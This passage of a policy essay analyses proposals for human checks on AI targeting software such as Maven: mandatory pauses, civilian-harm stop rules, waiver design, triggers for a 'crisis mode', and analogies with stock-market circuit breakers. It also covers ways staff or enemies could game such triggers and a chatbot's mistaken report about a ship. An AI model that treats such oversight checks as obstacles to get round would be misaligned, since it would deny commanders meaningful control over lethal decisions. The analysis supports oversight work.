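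The second Patriot accident is a better argument for the rule. After the Tornado accident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and this triggered an automatic engagement. He either didn't know the order would do this or had forgotten. A five-second "about to fire" warning on the screen might have been enough for someone to cancel, because the crew would have needed only to notice that something unintended was happening.

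The five-second minimum is best understood as a guess about how much delay a military would tolerate. That is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, and the group would let commanders require longer pauses where there are many civilians or the damage is hard to reverse. But if the minimum becomes law, people could mistake it for an official finding that five seconds is enough.

### A duty to show alternatives

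Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other possible targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the decision. Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker would also have to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If she can't, the authorisation pauses until she can, with no fixed waiting period.

For the warehouse near the port, the officer might start writing, "We are striking this building because it now stores missiles", and realise that nothing on the screen shows what it stores now. She might equally write "Missile storage, 91%" and carry on. Talbert warns that people under pressure will find such workarounds.

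He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it. If a challenge takes five clicks and approval takes one, tired staff will approve. This is probably the least burdensome of all the proposals, and it adds no delay when the officer has no doubts.

The duty to show alternatives would be harder to enforce, because a vendor could comply by adding two absurd explanations to every recommendation. An armed force could check for this by taking past cases in which the software's first answer was wrong and counting how often the alternatives included the right one. If they did so in only 10 of 100 cases, they would be of little use.

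Talbert doesn't name an official who would decide when to relax these rules, as he would in missile defence.

### A stop after civilian harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), by Brian Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes temporarily suspending an AI system from comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm from a strike. An independent reviewer would examine the data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's part in the strike. Hudson adapts the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level and resumes when it has fixed the cause.

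Bellingcat had authenticated video of a Tomahawk beside the school in Minab by 8 March, when the air campaign still had about four weeks to run. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all the US strikes in Iran, so suspending it under this rule would have forced staff back to much slower methods or halted most planned strikes. That prospect would give commanders a strong reason to prevent such errors, but also to dispute the evidence. The Pentagon has still not published its findings on Minab. The rule would therefore work only if somebody outside the command that carried out the strike decided whether the evidence was credible.

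Suspending Maven might also have left the cause in place. The school's outdated entry was in a separate database, and planners working without Maven would have used the same entry. A narrower pause could have been more useful and much less disruptive, for example a hold on every fixed target whose current use nobody had confirmed in the past year.

Hudson notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or compliance with the law. This condition has the advantage over Hudson's that it can be met before anyone dies. The chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship would have met it, because the report raised obvious doubts about reliability, but would not have met Hudson's, because the aircraft turned back.

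### Qualified users and named officers

Other proposals would control who uses the software. CSET recommends that people who use it in lethal operations pass examinations for their role, and that units be certified regularly. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer who records flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, much as the services already record accidents. These measures would produce the records needed to find out whether other rules work, such as how often officers skip a pause and what happened afterwards, but they would not delay a particular strike.

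In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers would review the software itself as a "means or method of warfare." The military would also keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning.

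How much this would slow a force depends on what "carefully" means. If it means five minutes at each of four stages (nomination, matching to a weapon, review and approval), a thousand targets would take 333 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. A large military can easily find 42 people for the first day of a war, but that is more than twice the 20 people who, it is hoped, can now do the work of 2,000.

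Naming an accountable person should make approvals less casual, but it doesn't correct earlier mistakes. The officer who approved the Minab strike apparently relied on a record that others had failed to correct for years. It would make sense to also name someone responsible for each record and set a date by which that person must reconfirm it.

### Judgments to reserve for people

Summers, in an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, argues that allied governments should agree which judgments to leave to humans before they finish building AI into targeting. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

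In Summers's example, intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for many deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But the building he is in is close to an important cultural site, and he is taking part in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire. He is also about to leave. More imagery of the building wouldn't settle whether killing him is worth ending the talks. Someone has to make that judgment and be accountable for the result, and a rule made in peacetime could at least ensure that this person is asked to decide.

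Summers suggests using AI as a standing critic, rather than using less of it, to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections while the process is under way. Summers also expects governments to trust the technology more than they now do. A standing critic could help, for example by reminding staff of an ally's objection to an earlier strike. But one based on the same outdated database would probably have approved the school in Minab as a target, so it would need other sources.

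The article also calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. The time available depends on the number of reviewers, as with the target lists in Gaza. Twenty teams working in parallel could spend 29 minutes on each decision.

### How the proposals compare

The proposals act at very different times, so an armed force could adopt several of them without having to choose.

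| Proposal | When it acts | What waits | Exceptions | What gets recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Seconds before an attack | The attack, for at least five seconds | Missile and projectile defence; a commander's waiver | Waivers, through notice to Congress |
| Duty to show alternatives (Talbert) | While an officer considers a target | Approval, until she can give a reason | Relaxed when seconds decide survival | The analyst's first judgment |
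| Review at every stage (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Throughout the targeting cycle | The target, until an operator has reviewed it | None named | The accountable person, logs and model reasoning |
| Qualification and certification (CSET) | Before deployment, then at intervals | Use by people or units that have not qualified | None named | Incidents and performance |
| Civilian stop rule (Hudson) | After grave civilian harm | Use of the system in comparable missions | None named | A review and a public explanation |
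| Reserved judgments (Summers, in War on the Rocks) | Before a war | Any decision that allies reserve for a person | The boundary may move as AI improves | Enough to audit how the system chose a target |

Most of the entries under exceptions give little detail. Having no waiver encourages people to ignore the rule in an emergency, but if the waiver is too easy to get, the rule may soon have no effect. The five-second proposal has the most carefully considered exceptions, although its wait is the least likely to produce new information.

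Only the review at every stage would clearly have required someone to recheck the Minab building before the strike, and it would still have failed if each reviewer had opened the same record.

### What US policy requires now

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with testing and review by senior officials. It doesn't define what level is appropriate or set a minimum time for exercising judgment. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

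The directive does not cover decision-support software, so whether it applies to a given image classifier depends on how the classifier's output is used. It applies if the output sends a missile to a target without further human action, but not if the output goes to an officer who clicks "Approve" three seconds later, even though the officer may have contributed almost nothing to the decision.

An officer who receives an AI recommendation must still follow the ordinary targeting rules and the law of war. But no known public US policy sets a minimum time for reviewing the recommendation or requires the software to show how old its evidence is. Commanders can impose such requirements, which other commanders can remove.

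Allied policies are also general. NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither provision specifies how long an officer should spend reviewing a recommendation.

### The pressure for speed

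Current US policy is mostly aimed at removing delays. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. The strategy also calls for the military to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

It therefore matters whether a pause rule is set by law or by Pentagon policy. The board could waive a certification requirement set only by Pentagon policy, at least if the requirement counts as testing, but it could not waive an act of Congress. A 30-day cycle would also make CSET's idea of certifying units harder to carry out, because a unit that qualified with one model in March might be using another in May.

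On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight but feasible for modest changes. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked in a letter what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

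The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the summary in Small Wars Journal, and for a yearly review of the directive. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither names an office to check reliability nor directs money to the work. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it also keeps accountability for military AI inside the chain of command. The kind of independent review Hudson wants would need a different arrangement.

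Software companies have little room to impose pauses themselves. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The June memorandum adds that contracts should prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. There is a good argument for this, since few people would want a company to be able to switch off an army's software during a battle. But it means any duty to pause has to come from the government.

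The government has reduced its capacity to test. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain that last year's defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The team assigned to develop it still did not exist by August 2026, although its deadline had passed. Without such tests, nobody can set a sensible evidence threshold, because nobody knows how often a system is right when it reports 95% confidence.

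A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, shows how the same administration handles delay elsewhere. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo concerns approvals for equipment and doesn't change the rules for operating it. Usually the person seeking a waiver has to justify it, but here the person refusing a request must justify the refusal. That is sensible when troops urgently need a drone jammer, but it would be a bad model for targeting, where the person who hesitates is often the last safeguard.

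More of these rules may soon move to a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

### The people who were meant to object

The Pentagon once created a staff whose work included questioning the choice of targets. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The following year the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which provided for specialists at the major commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and measures against misidentification and confirmation bias.

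The plan addressed much the same problem as crisis mode would, but with people instead of software. A specialist who knows an area can notice that a "naval facility" has a playground, and it is her job to raise it. But after the cuts under Hegseth, Centcom had only one such specialist left, far too few to look at the first day's 1,000 targets.

Any rule that requires a second reviewer depends on decisions like these. A screen can stay locked until a civilian-harm specialist confirms a building's use, but if no specialist is on duty, the commander will soon seek the waiver.

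### What Congress may require

Congress has shown more interest in the problem since Iran. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). New rules would most likely come through the annual defence authorisation bill.

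The most relevant provision is in the House Armed Services Committee's May text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies and extend them to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. This would close the gap in Directive 3000.09. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

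The Pentagon would have to sort systems by how they are used and how serious the consequences could be, then set requirements for oversight, human intervention and records for each category. In principle, this could support a crisis mode with stricter checks on the gravest decisions. But the text leaves the content of the requirements to the Pentagon and sets no minimum time. It also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after their software, models or data change, and doesn't require the Pentagon to suspend any operation while officials write the new policy. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would report to Congress which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. Those reports could be valuable because the public currently can't tell whether the Pentagon has ever suspended a targeting tool for making mistakes.

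The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, is more specific. Liang reports that systems would have to let humans supervise and intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An operation like the one against the Chinese ship would then leave an official record, even though nobody fired. The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not require a pause before an ordinary strike.

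Some of the other proposals would not cover decision support. When a bipartisan group in the House called for human oversight in July, Representative Don Beyer said that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill someone, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Maven already meets that standard, because a person formally approves each strike, however quickly. Another draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), ties a requirement for human judgment to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". That would let the Pentagon change what the law requires by rewriting its own directive.

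None of this was law by late November. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, while Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text. If the House provision survives, the Pentagon will have a year to decide what checks decision-support software needs. Otherwise, it will be free to choose whether to include such checks in the new directive.

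## What should switch crisis mode on, and who may switch it off?

The House bill would have the Pentagon sort AI systems by how serious the consequences of their use could be. Crisis mode needs a trigger that also depends on the decision, because the same system can recommend striking a radar in an empty desert and, a minute later, a building next to a nuclear reactor. The main candidates are the target, the state of the data, the pace of approvals and the political situation.

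### Four kinds of trigger

A target trigger turns on stricter checks for certain places and objects, such as schools, nuclear sites and ships of nuclear powers. Software can compare a target's coordinates with a list of such places or look for them in images. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, describes warning systems that detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an AI-assisted attack on nuclear weapons infrastructure could prompt nuclear retaliation, so nuclear sites belong on the list. But this trigger depends on accurate labels, so it fails when a school is on file as a naval facility.

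A data trigger responds to evidence that is old, contradictory or from a single source. Software can check for these fairly easily by reading dates and comparing entries. But it will miss an old record that somebody has re-saved with a new date, and it can't detect contradictory evidence in a system it can't access, such as the 2019 remarks on Minab. The trigger could also go off constantly in a force that has neglected its database.

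A tempo trigger compares the number of approvals with the number of people available to review them. If each review takes ten minutes, six reviewers can handle 36 targets an hour, and the trigger should go off at the 37th. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had helped US forces strike 2,000 separate targets in Iran in four days. That averages about 21 an hour, which four reviewers on duty around the clock could manage. But about half of those strikes came in the first 24 hours, when ten-minute reviews would have required seven reviewers. With only four on duty, a trigger based on the four-day average would have missed the first day's overload.

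The political situation is the hardest to measure. Software can count ships, flights and hostile statements, but it can't reliably interpret them. RSIS gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Other governments could interpret the exercises as a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. A person should therefore decide when a crisis has begun, though she may decide too late. Because an internal alert is easier to reverse than a deployment, crisis mode could let staff raise an alert on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before a ship leaves port.

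Here is how each trigger might have worked in the two cases from 2026:

| Trigger | School in Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Target | No, because the record said "naval facility" | Yes, as a ship of a nuclear power |
| Data | Yes, if the record showed when someone last confirmed the building's use | Yes, if the report showed that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Tempo | Perhaps, depending on how many reviewers were on duty | No, because it was a single operation |
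| Political situation | Yes, but for every other target that day too | Only if leaders had declared a crisis with China as well as Iran |

Only the data trigger could have singled out both mistakes, so it is the best one to build first. It depends on the military recording provenance properly.

### How stock exchanges set their triggers

Stock exchanges have much more experience with automatic pauses. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount, to give traders time to take in the news and buyers time to return. US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day.

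US stock exchanges have had trouble setting the right trigger for trading halts, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. The first trigger was a 250-point fall in the index, which was then 12%. By October 1997 the trigger was 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.54%, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour, prices fell further when it resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that the triggers were far too low. A tempo trigger set at a fixed number of approvals would likewise go out of date as a force hired more reviewers.

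The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and then reversed within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for one cent. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the breaker, because the rules allowed no such halt after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the fall came after that. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm set off flash crash*, a fund had been selling futures, which are contracts tied to the future value of the index, through a program that took account only of trading volume, not price or time.

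A much smaller pause seems to have helped. At 2:45:28 the Chicago futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. This doesn't show that five seconds is enough for an officer to review a strike, because trading programs can place new orders in a fraction of a second and nobody had to examine a photograph. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported an advisory committee's warning that five seconds might be too short even for markets after major news.

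After the crash, regulators introduced pauses for single stocks and made the market-wide pause more sensitive. They first required a five-minute halt in any stock covered by the rule whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2012 they approved new market-wide rules. A fall of 7% now stops all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The military equivalent of halting a single stock is pausing action on one doubtful target while the rest of the operation continues.

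The 7% trigger went off four times in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and a financial industry regulator, advised by trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. After each halt the index fell further, to lows between 8% and 12% below the previous day's close. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that purchases of the hardest-hit stocks also increased, and it concluded that the halts were stabilising on balance.

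China's stock market circuit breaker lasted less than a week. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank. Both triggers went off on 4 January and again on 7 January, when prices reached the second trigger one minute after the first halt ended, as DW reported. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

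### The magnet effect

A likely reason for China's trouble is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt and so bring it closer. Suppose the index is down 4%, trading will stop at 5%, and an investor needs cash today. She sells immediately, which pushes the index closer to 5% and gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. In China, the second trigger was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it stopped trading until the next day.

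*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile as they approached the trigger, which made a halt more likely. Data on US index futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly fitted the model. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen concludes that a trigger set too close to ordinary price movements will backfire.

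Other studies differ on how common the effect is. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. Most of these concern limits on individual stocks or futures, and a few found that prices moved away from the limit. The two listed studies of China's 2016 breaker reach opposite conclusions. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

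The magnet effect is hard to test because prices near a trigger are already falling for some other reason, and nobody can observe the same day without a breaker. The evidence is strong enough to treat the effect as a real risk of a badly placed trigger, but not to assume that every pause will cause it.

Stricter checks could prompt military staff and commanders to rush decisions before the checks take effect, though nobody seems to have measured this. If the checks begin at midnight, staff have a reason to approve as many targets as they can before then. A commander who expects a crisis to be declared tomorrow may launch a strike today to avoid them. One remedy is to apply the new checks to every target not yet struck, including those already approved, so that approving a target early gains nothing.

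A tempo trigger encourages officers to rush because each approval uses up part of a shared allowance. A data trigger mostly avoids this, since approving one target does not make the evidence for another any older. Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. In a targeting cell, one such sign would be officers approving targets without opening the evidence, which software can record.

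### Could a circuit breaker work between armies?

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a military circuit breaker modelled on the market's response to the Flash Crash. It warns that opposing AI systems could react to each other so fast that a skirmish becomes a war before commanders understand what is happening. The breaker would depend on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. Arms treaties would require every military AI system to include it. If the metric rose too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while sensors kept running so commanders could see what was happening.

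The proposal acknowledges that an exchange can halt every trader, whereas nobody has central control over a battlefield. One-sided pauses may also backfire. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges did not, and regulators initially suspected that this had made matters worse, as Euromoney's *FX comment* reported.

Even willing partners find it hard to stop at the same time. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange learned of each stock-market halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after the halt began. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. Militaries could not reverse a missile strike the way options exchanges cancelled around 5,000 trades that came through after the halts.

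A treaty is also unlikely soon. A UN expert group has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). In February 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes. The circuit-breaker proposal cites the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a precedent. However, checking software settings would be harder than counting chemical shells, because an army could change the settings minutes after inspectors left.

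The metric would also be a problem, because armies hide their numbers and movements, whereas a share index is a single public number. A cyberattack on a nuclear warning system might involve a dozen people and open no new front, yet be more dangerous than a large border battle. A surprise attacker could also seize an objective in the first hour and then benefit when the circuit breaker froze the counterattack. The proposal would let defenders respond proportionally and accepts that they might suffer short-term defeats. But both sides usually claim to be the defender, and software cannot settle the dispute.

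A breaker that applies only to a force's own decisions avoids most of these problems. In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University article, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, together with decision logs that others can audit. They would adjust the software's autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These two rules conflict when a crisis is both risky and urgent, as it often is. Annett and Giordano don't specify which rule should take priority or where the thresholds should lie.

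One workable answer would be to put a checkpoint before each step that is hard to take back, such as the first strike on a country's territory or the first attack on a nuclear power's forces. Software could recognise many of these steps from the location and type of target. The checkpoints would be rare, so people would be less likely to get used to clicking through them. Immediate self-defence would need an exception.

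### False alarms, provocation and evasion

Several triggers that are sensible individually can together switch on crisis mode far too often. Suppose each of the four wrongly flags 10% of sound recommendations, independently of the others. If any one trigger is enough to switch on crisis mode, 34% of sound recommendations will get the full set of checks. Requiring two triggers at once cuts this to about 5%, but might have let the Minab school through because of its label. Matching the check to the trigger would be better. An old record should prompt someone to look for recent evidence, which may take ten minutes, but need not send the case to a general.

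An enemy who learns what causes a pause can try to provoke one. He could paint a hospital symbol on a depot, plant contradictory reports or put out enough decoys to overload the reviewers. Markets have a similar problem. Sifat and Mohamad cite a study of suspicious trading in France near the trigger, which suggested that manipulators could exploit a breaker. The enemy gains least if the pause ends as soon as a specified check succeeds. If a drone is already overhead to make that check, a false hospital might gain him five minutes, whereas a fixed one-hour timer would give him the whole hour every time.

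One theoretical paper on markets recommends adding some randomness so that traders can't plan around a halt. Random pauses would be hard to justify in combat, but random inspections of deliberate targets would be useful. If staff fully checked 2% of the recommendations that set off no trigger, they would do about 20 checks per 1,000, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. Over time, these checks would also show how many errors the triggers were missing.

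A force's own staff can evade a trigger too, often without thinking of it as cheating. If any strike expected to kill 30 civilians needs a senior review, planners can divide it into two strikes expected to kill 15 each. They can relabel a school as an "administrative building". If dynamic targets get lighter checks, planners can leave a fixed target out of the plan until it becomes urgent.

To prevent this, the software should add together all strikes planned on the same site within a day or so, and keep the original label visible after someone changes it. A second person should have to agree before anyone changes a label that has already set off a trigger. Auditors should look for cases that cluster just below a limit. If planners estimate 28 or 29 civilian deaths far more often than 31 or 32, they are probably adjusting their estimates to stay below the limit.

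### Designing the waiver

How often officers will need a waiver depends first on the default setting. If crisis mode is off by default, somebody has to ask for delay, often when everyone around them wants speed. The administration reportedly wanted an overwhelming first assault on Iran, so it is hard to imagine a staff officer switching on extra checks the night before. For deliberate strikes, the target and data triggers should therefore be on by default. For defence against incoming missiles, compulsory pauses should be off by default, because even asking for a waiver could take too long.

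A waiver should skip only one named check on one target. For example, if a missile launch seems imminent, a colonel might let an officer proceed against a warehouse near a port without a second analyst's review. The screen should still show that nobody has confirmed the building's function for six years. A waiver for a whole operation is much more dangerous because it could remove the checks from every target at once, so it should need approval from a higher rank.

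The rank required to waive checks should balance independence against availability. A junior officer who has spent all night preparing a strike is the wrong person to waive its checks, but a general may be asleep or busy. If 100 cases a day reach the general and she spends five minutes on each, waivers will take more than eight hours of her day. She will either delegate them or sign without reading. A duty officer outside the unit that proposed the strike would often be a better choice, with a named deputy in case the duty officer doesn't answer.

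A second person's consent helps if he can see the evidence and is free to refuse. He should not work for the first officer or be judged by the number of strikes that go ahead. When seconds matter, one person may have to decide alone, with the second reviewing the decision afterwards.

The log should record which trigger went off, which check the officer skipped and why, who agreed, and what forces later found at the site. The last item is the most useful, but also the easiest to leave blank. Suppose officers waive 90% of the pauses caused by one trigger. If nearly all those targets later prove genuine, the trigger is probably too sensitive and the military should change it. If many were mistakes, officers are waiving pauses too readily. A high waiver rate alone can't distinguish the two, just as a high rate of overridden drug alerts doesn't prove that doctors are careless.

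Waivers should also expire automatically. One granted at 03:00 because of an expected missile launch should end at, say, 04:00 unless someone renews it with a new reason. Otherwise, an exception made on the first night of a war could still apply a month later. Renewals need a limit too, because 24 one-hour waivers in a row amount to a day without the check. After the third, for example, the request could go to a more senior officer.

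Crisis mode should end only when a named commander decides to end it. US market halts end automatically after 15 minutes, which works because an auction then sets new prices from the orders that have built up. Waiting does not establish what is inside a warehouse, so if the time allowed for a check on a deliberate target runs out, the strike should stay on hold until someone completes the check or signs a waiver. The commander should have to reconsider crisis mode at fixed intervals, perhaps every 24 hours, because staff who work under emergency rules for months will start to treat them as routine.

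## Would the side that slows down lose?

Every check in crisis mode takes time, and an enemy may skip them all. A force that waits for a second source could lose to one that acts on the first report, even if the faster force makes more mistakes.

### The case for speed

When targets can move, the faster force has an advantage that grows over time. In the earlier example, half of all launchers leave within 20 minutes. A force that needs 10 minutes to strike will find about 71% of them still there, and one that needs 30 minutes will find about 35%. The launchers that get away can fire at airfields, which leaves the slower force with fewer aircraft the next day. They can also fire at cities, so a delay meant to protect civilians may kill some.

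Crews under missile attack have even less time to pause, since they can lose the ship in a few seconds. An enemy who learns of a mandatory pause can also provoke one, or plan an attack that finishes before the pause ends.

Speed might even prevent a war, because a government that expects a reply within minutes has less hope of seizing an island before anyone can respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A country that promises to check before responding gives up some of that credibility.

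People in and around the US military hold versions of this view. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that advantage is shifting to forces that can act across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace "at computational speed". Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had given the command "more opportunities to target" and called Maven "exceptionally critical to our function", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the technology makes US troops "50 times more productive than the adversary".

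Sankar's example doesn't support that number. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person has now planned twice as many in two weeks. That would cut the work per target by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600, but it compares the United States with its own past, so it doesn't show how much faster US staffs are than Iran's, let alone China's.

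Annett's argument is also less one-sided than her language about tempo suggests. She wants human control to tighten and loosen as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change, with the closest control reserved for decisions that commit a country to a course of action. Crisis mode is one way to adjust control like this.

### What a check would cost

The argument for speed is most convincing when the enemy sets the timetable, but in a planned strike the attacker sets it. Staff can check fixed targets for weeks beforehand without losing surprise, because nobody in the target country notices when an analyst compares old satellite images or reads a school's website. If 20 of the 1,000 targets in the first wave are still in doubt on the day, the commander can leave them out, which makes the wave 2% smaller.

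Software that speeds up planning also leaves more time for checking. Sankar's comparison in his CBS interview implied that staff time per target had fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. With a ten-minute check added to each target, planning would still be more than 20 times faster than before. This argument is weaker against a rival with equally good software, who could skip the check and act ten minutes sooner. But acting sooner helps the rival only if the target might move or fire in those ten minutes.

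Striking the wrong people can also help the enemy. In 2010 Luke Condra and colleagues compared Afghan districts over time and estimated that an average incident in which NATO-led forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more violent incidents in the district over the next six weeks. The insurgents there lived among the people they recruited, so a war between states may not follow the same pattern. Still, a force that doubles its pace of strikes and keeps the same error rate will make such mistakes twice as often.

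None of this helps much when a launcher is about to drive away or a missile is already in the air, and in those cases the advocates of speed are mostly right.

### What Iran and Somalia can show

By 31 March, the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration was claiming 11,000 targets struck in Iran, Democracy Now! reported. After the first day's 1,000, that averages roughly 320 a day. Seven reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift a day, could check that many at ten minutes per target. For most of the campaign, the military had time for checks if it was willing to assign the staff.

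The count shows that US forces could strike quickly, but not what the strikes achieved or how many hit the wrong target. There is no similar campaign without Maven to compare this one with. The United States also chose when the war began, so the campaign can't show how a slower force would do if a rival as fast as the United States attacked first.

Somalia offers a comparison over time. In Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked at alleged US strikes there before and after Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. A summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives these figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

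| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

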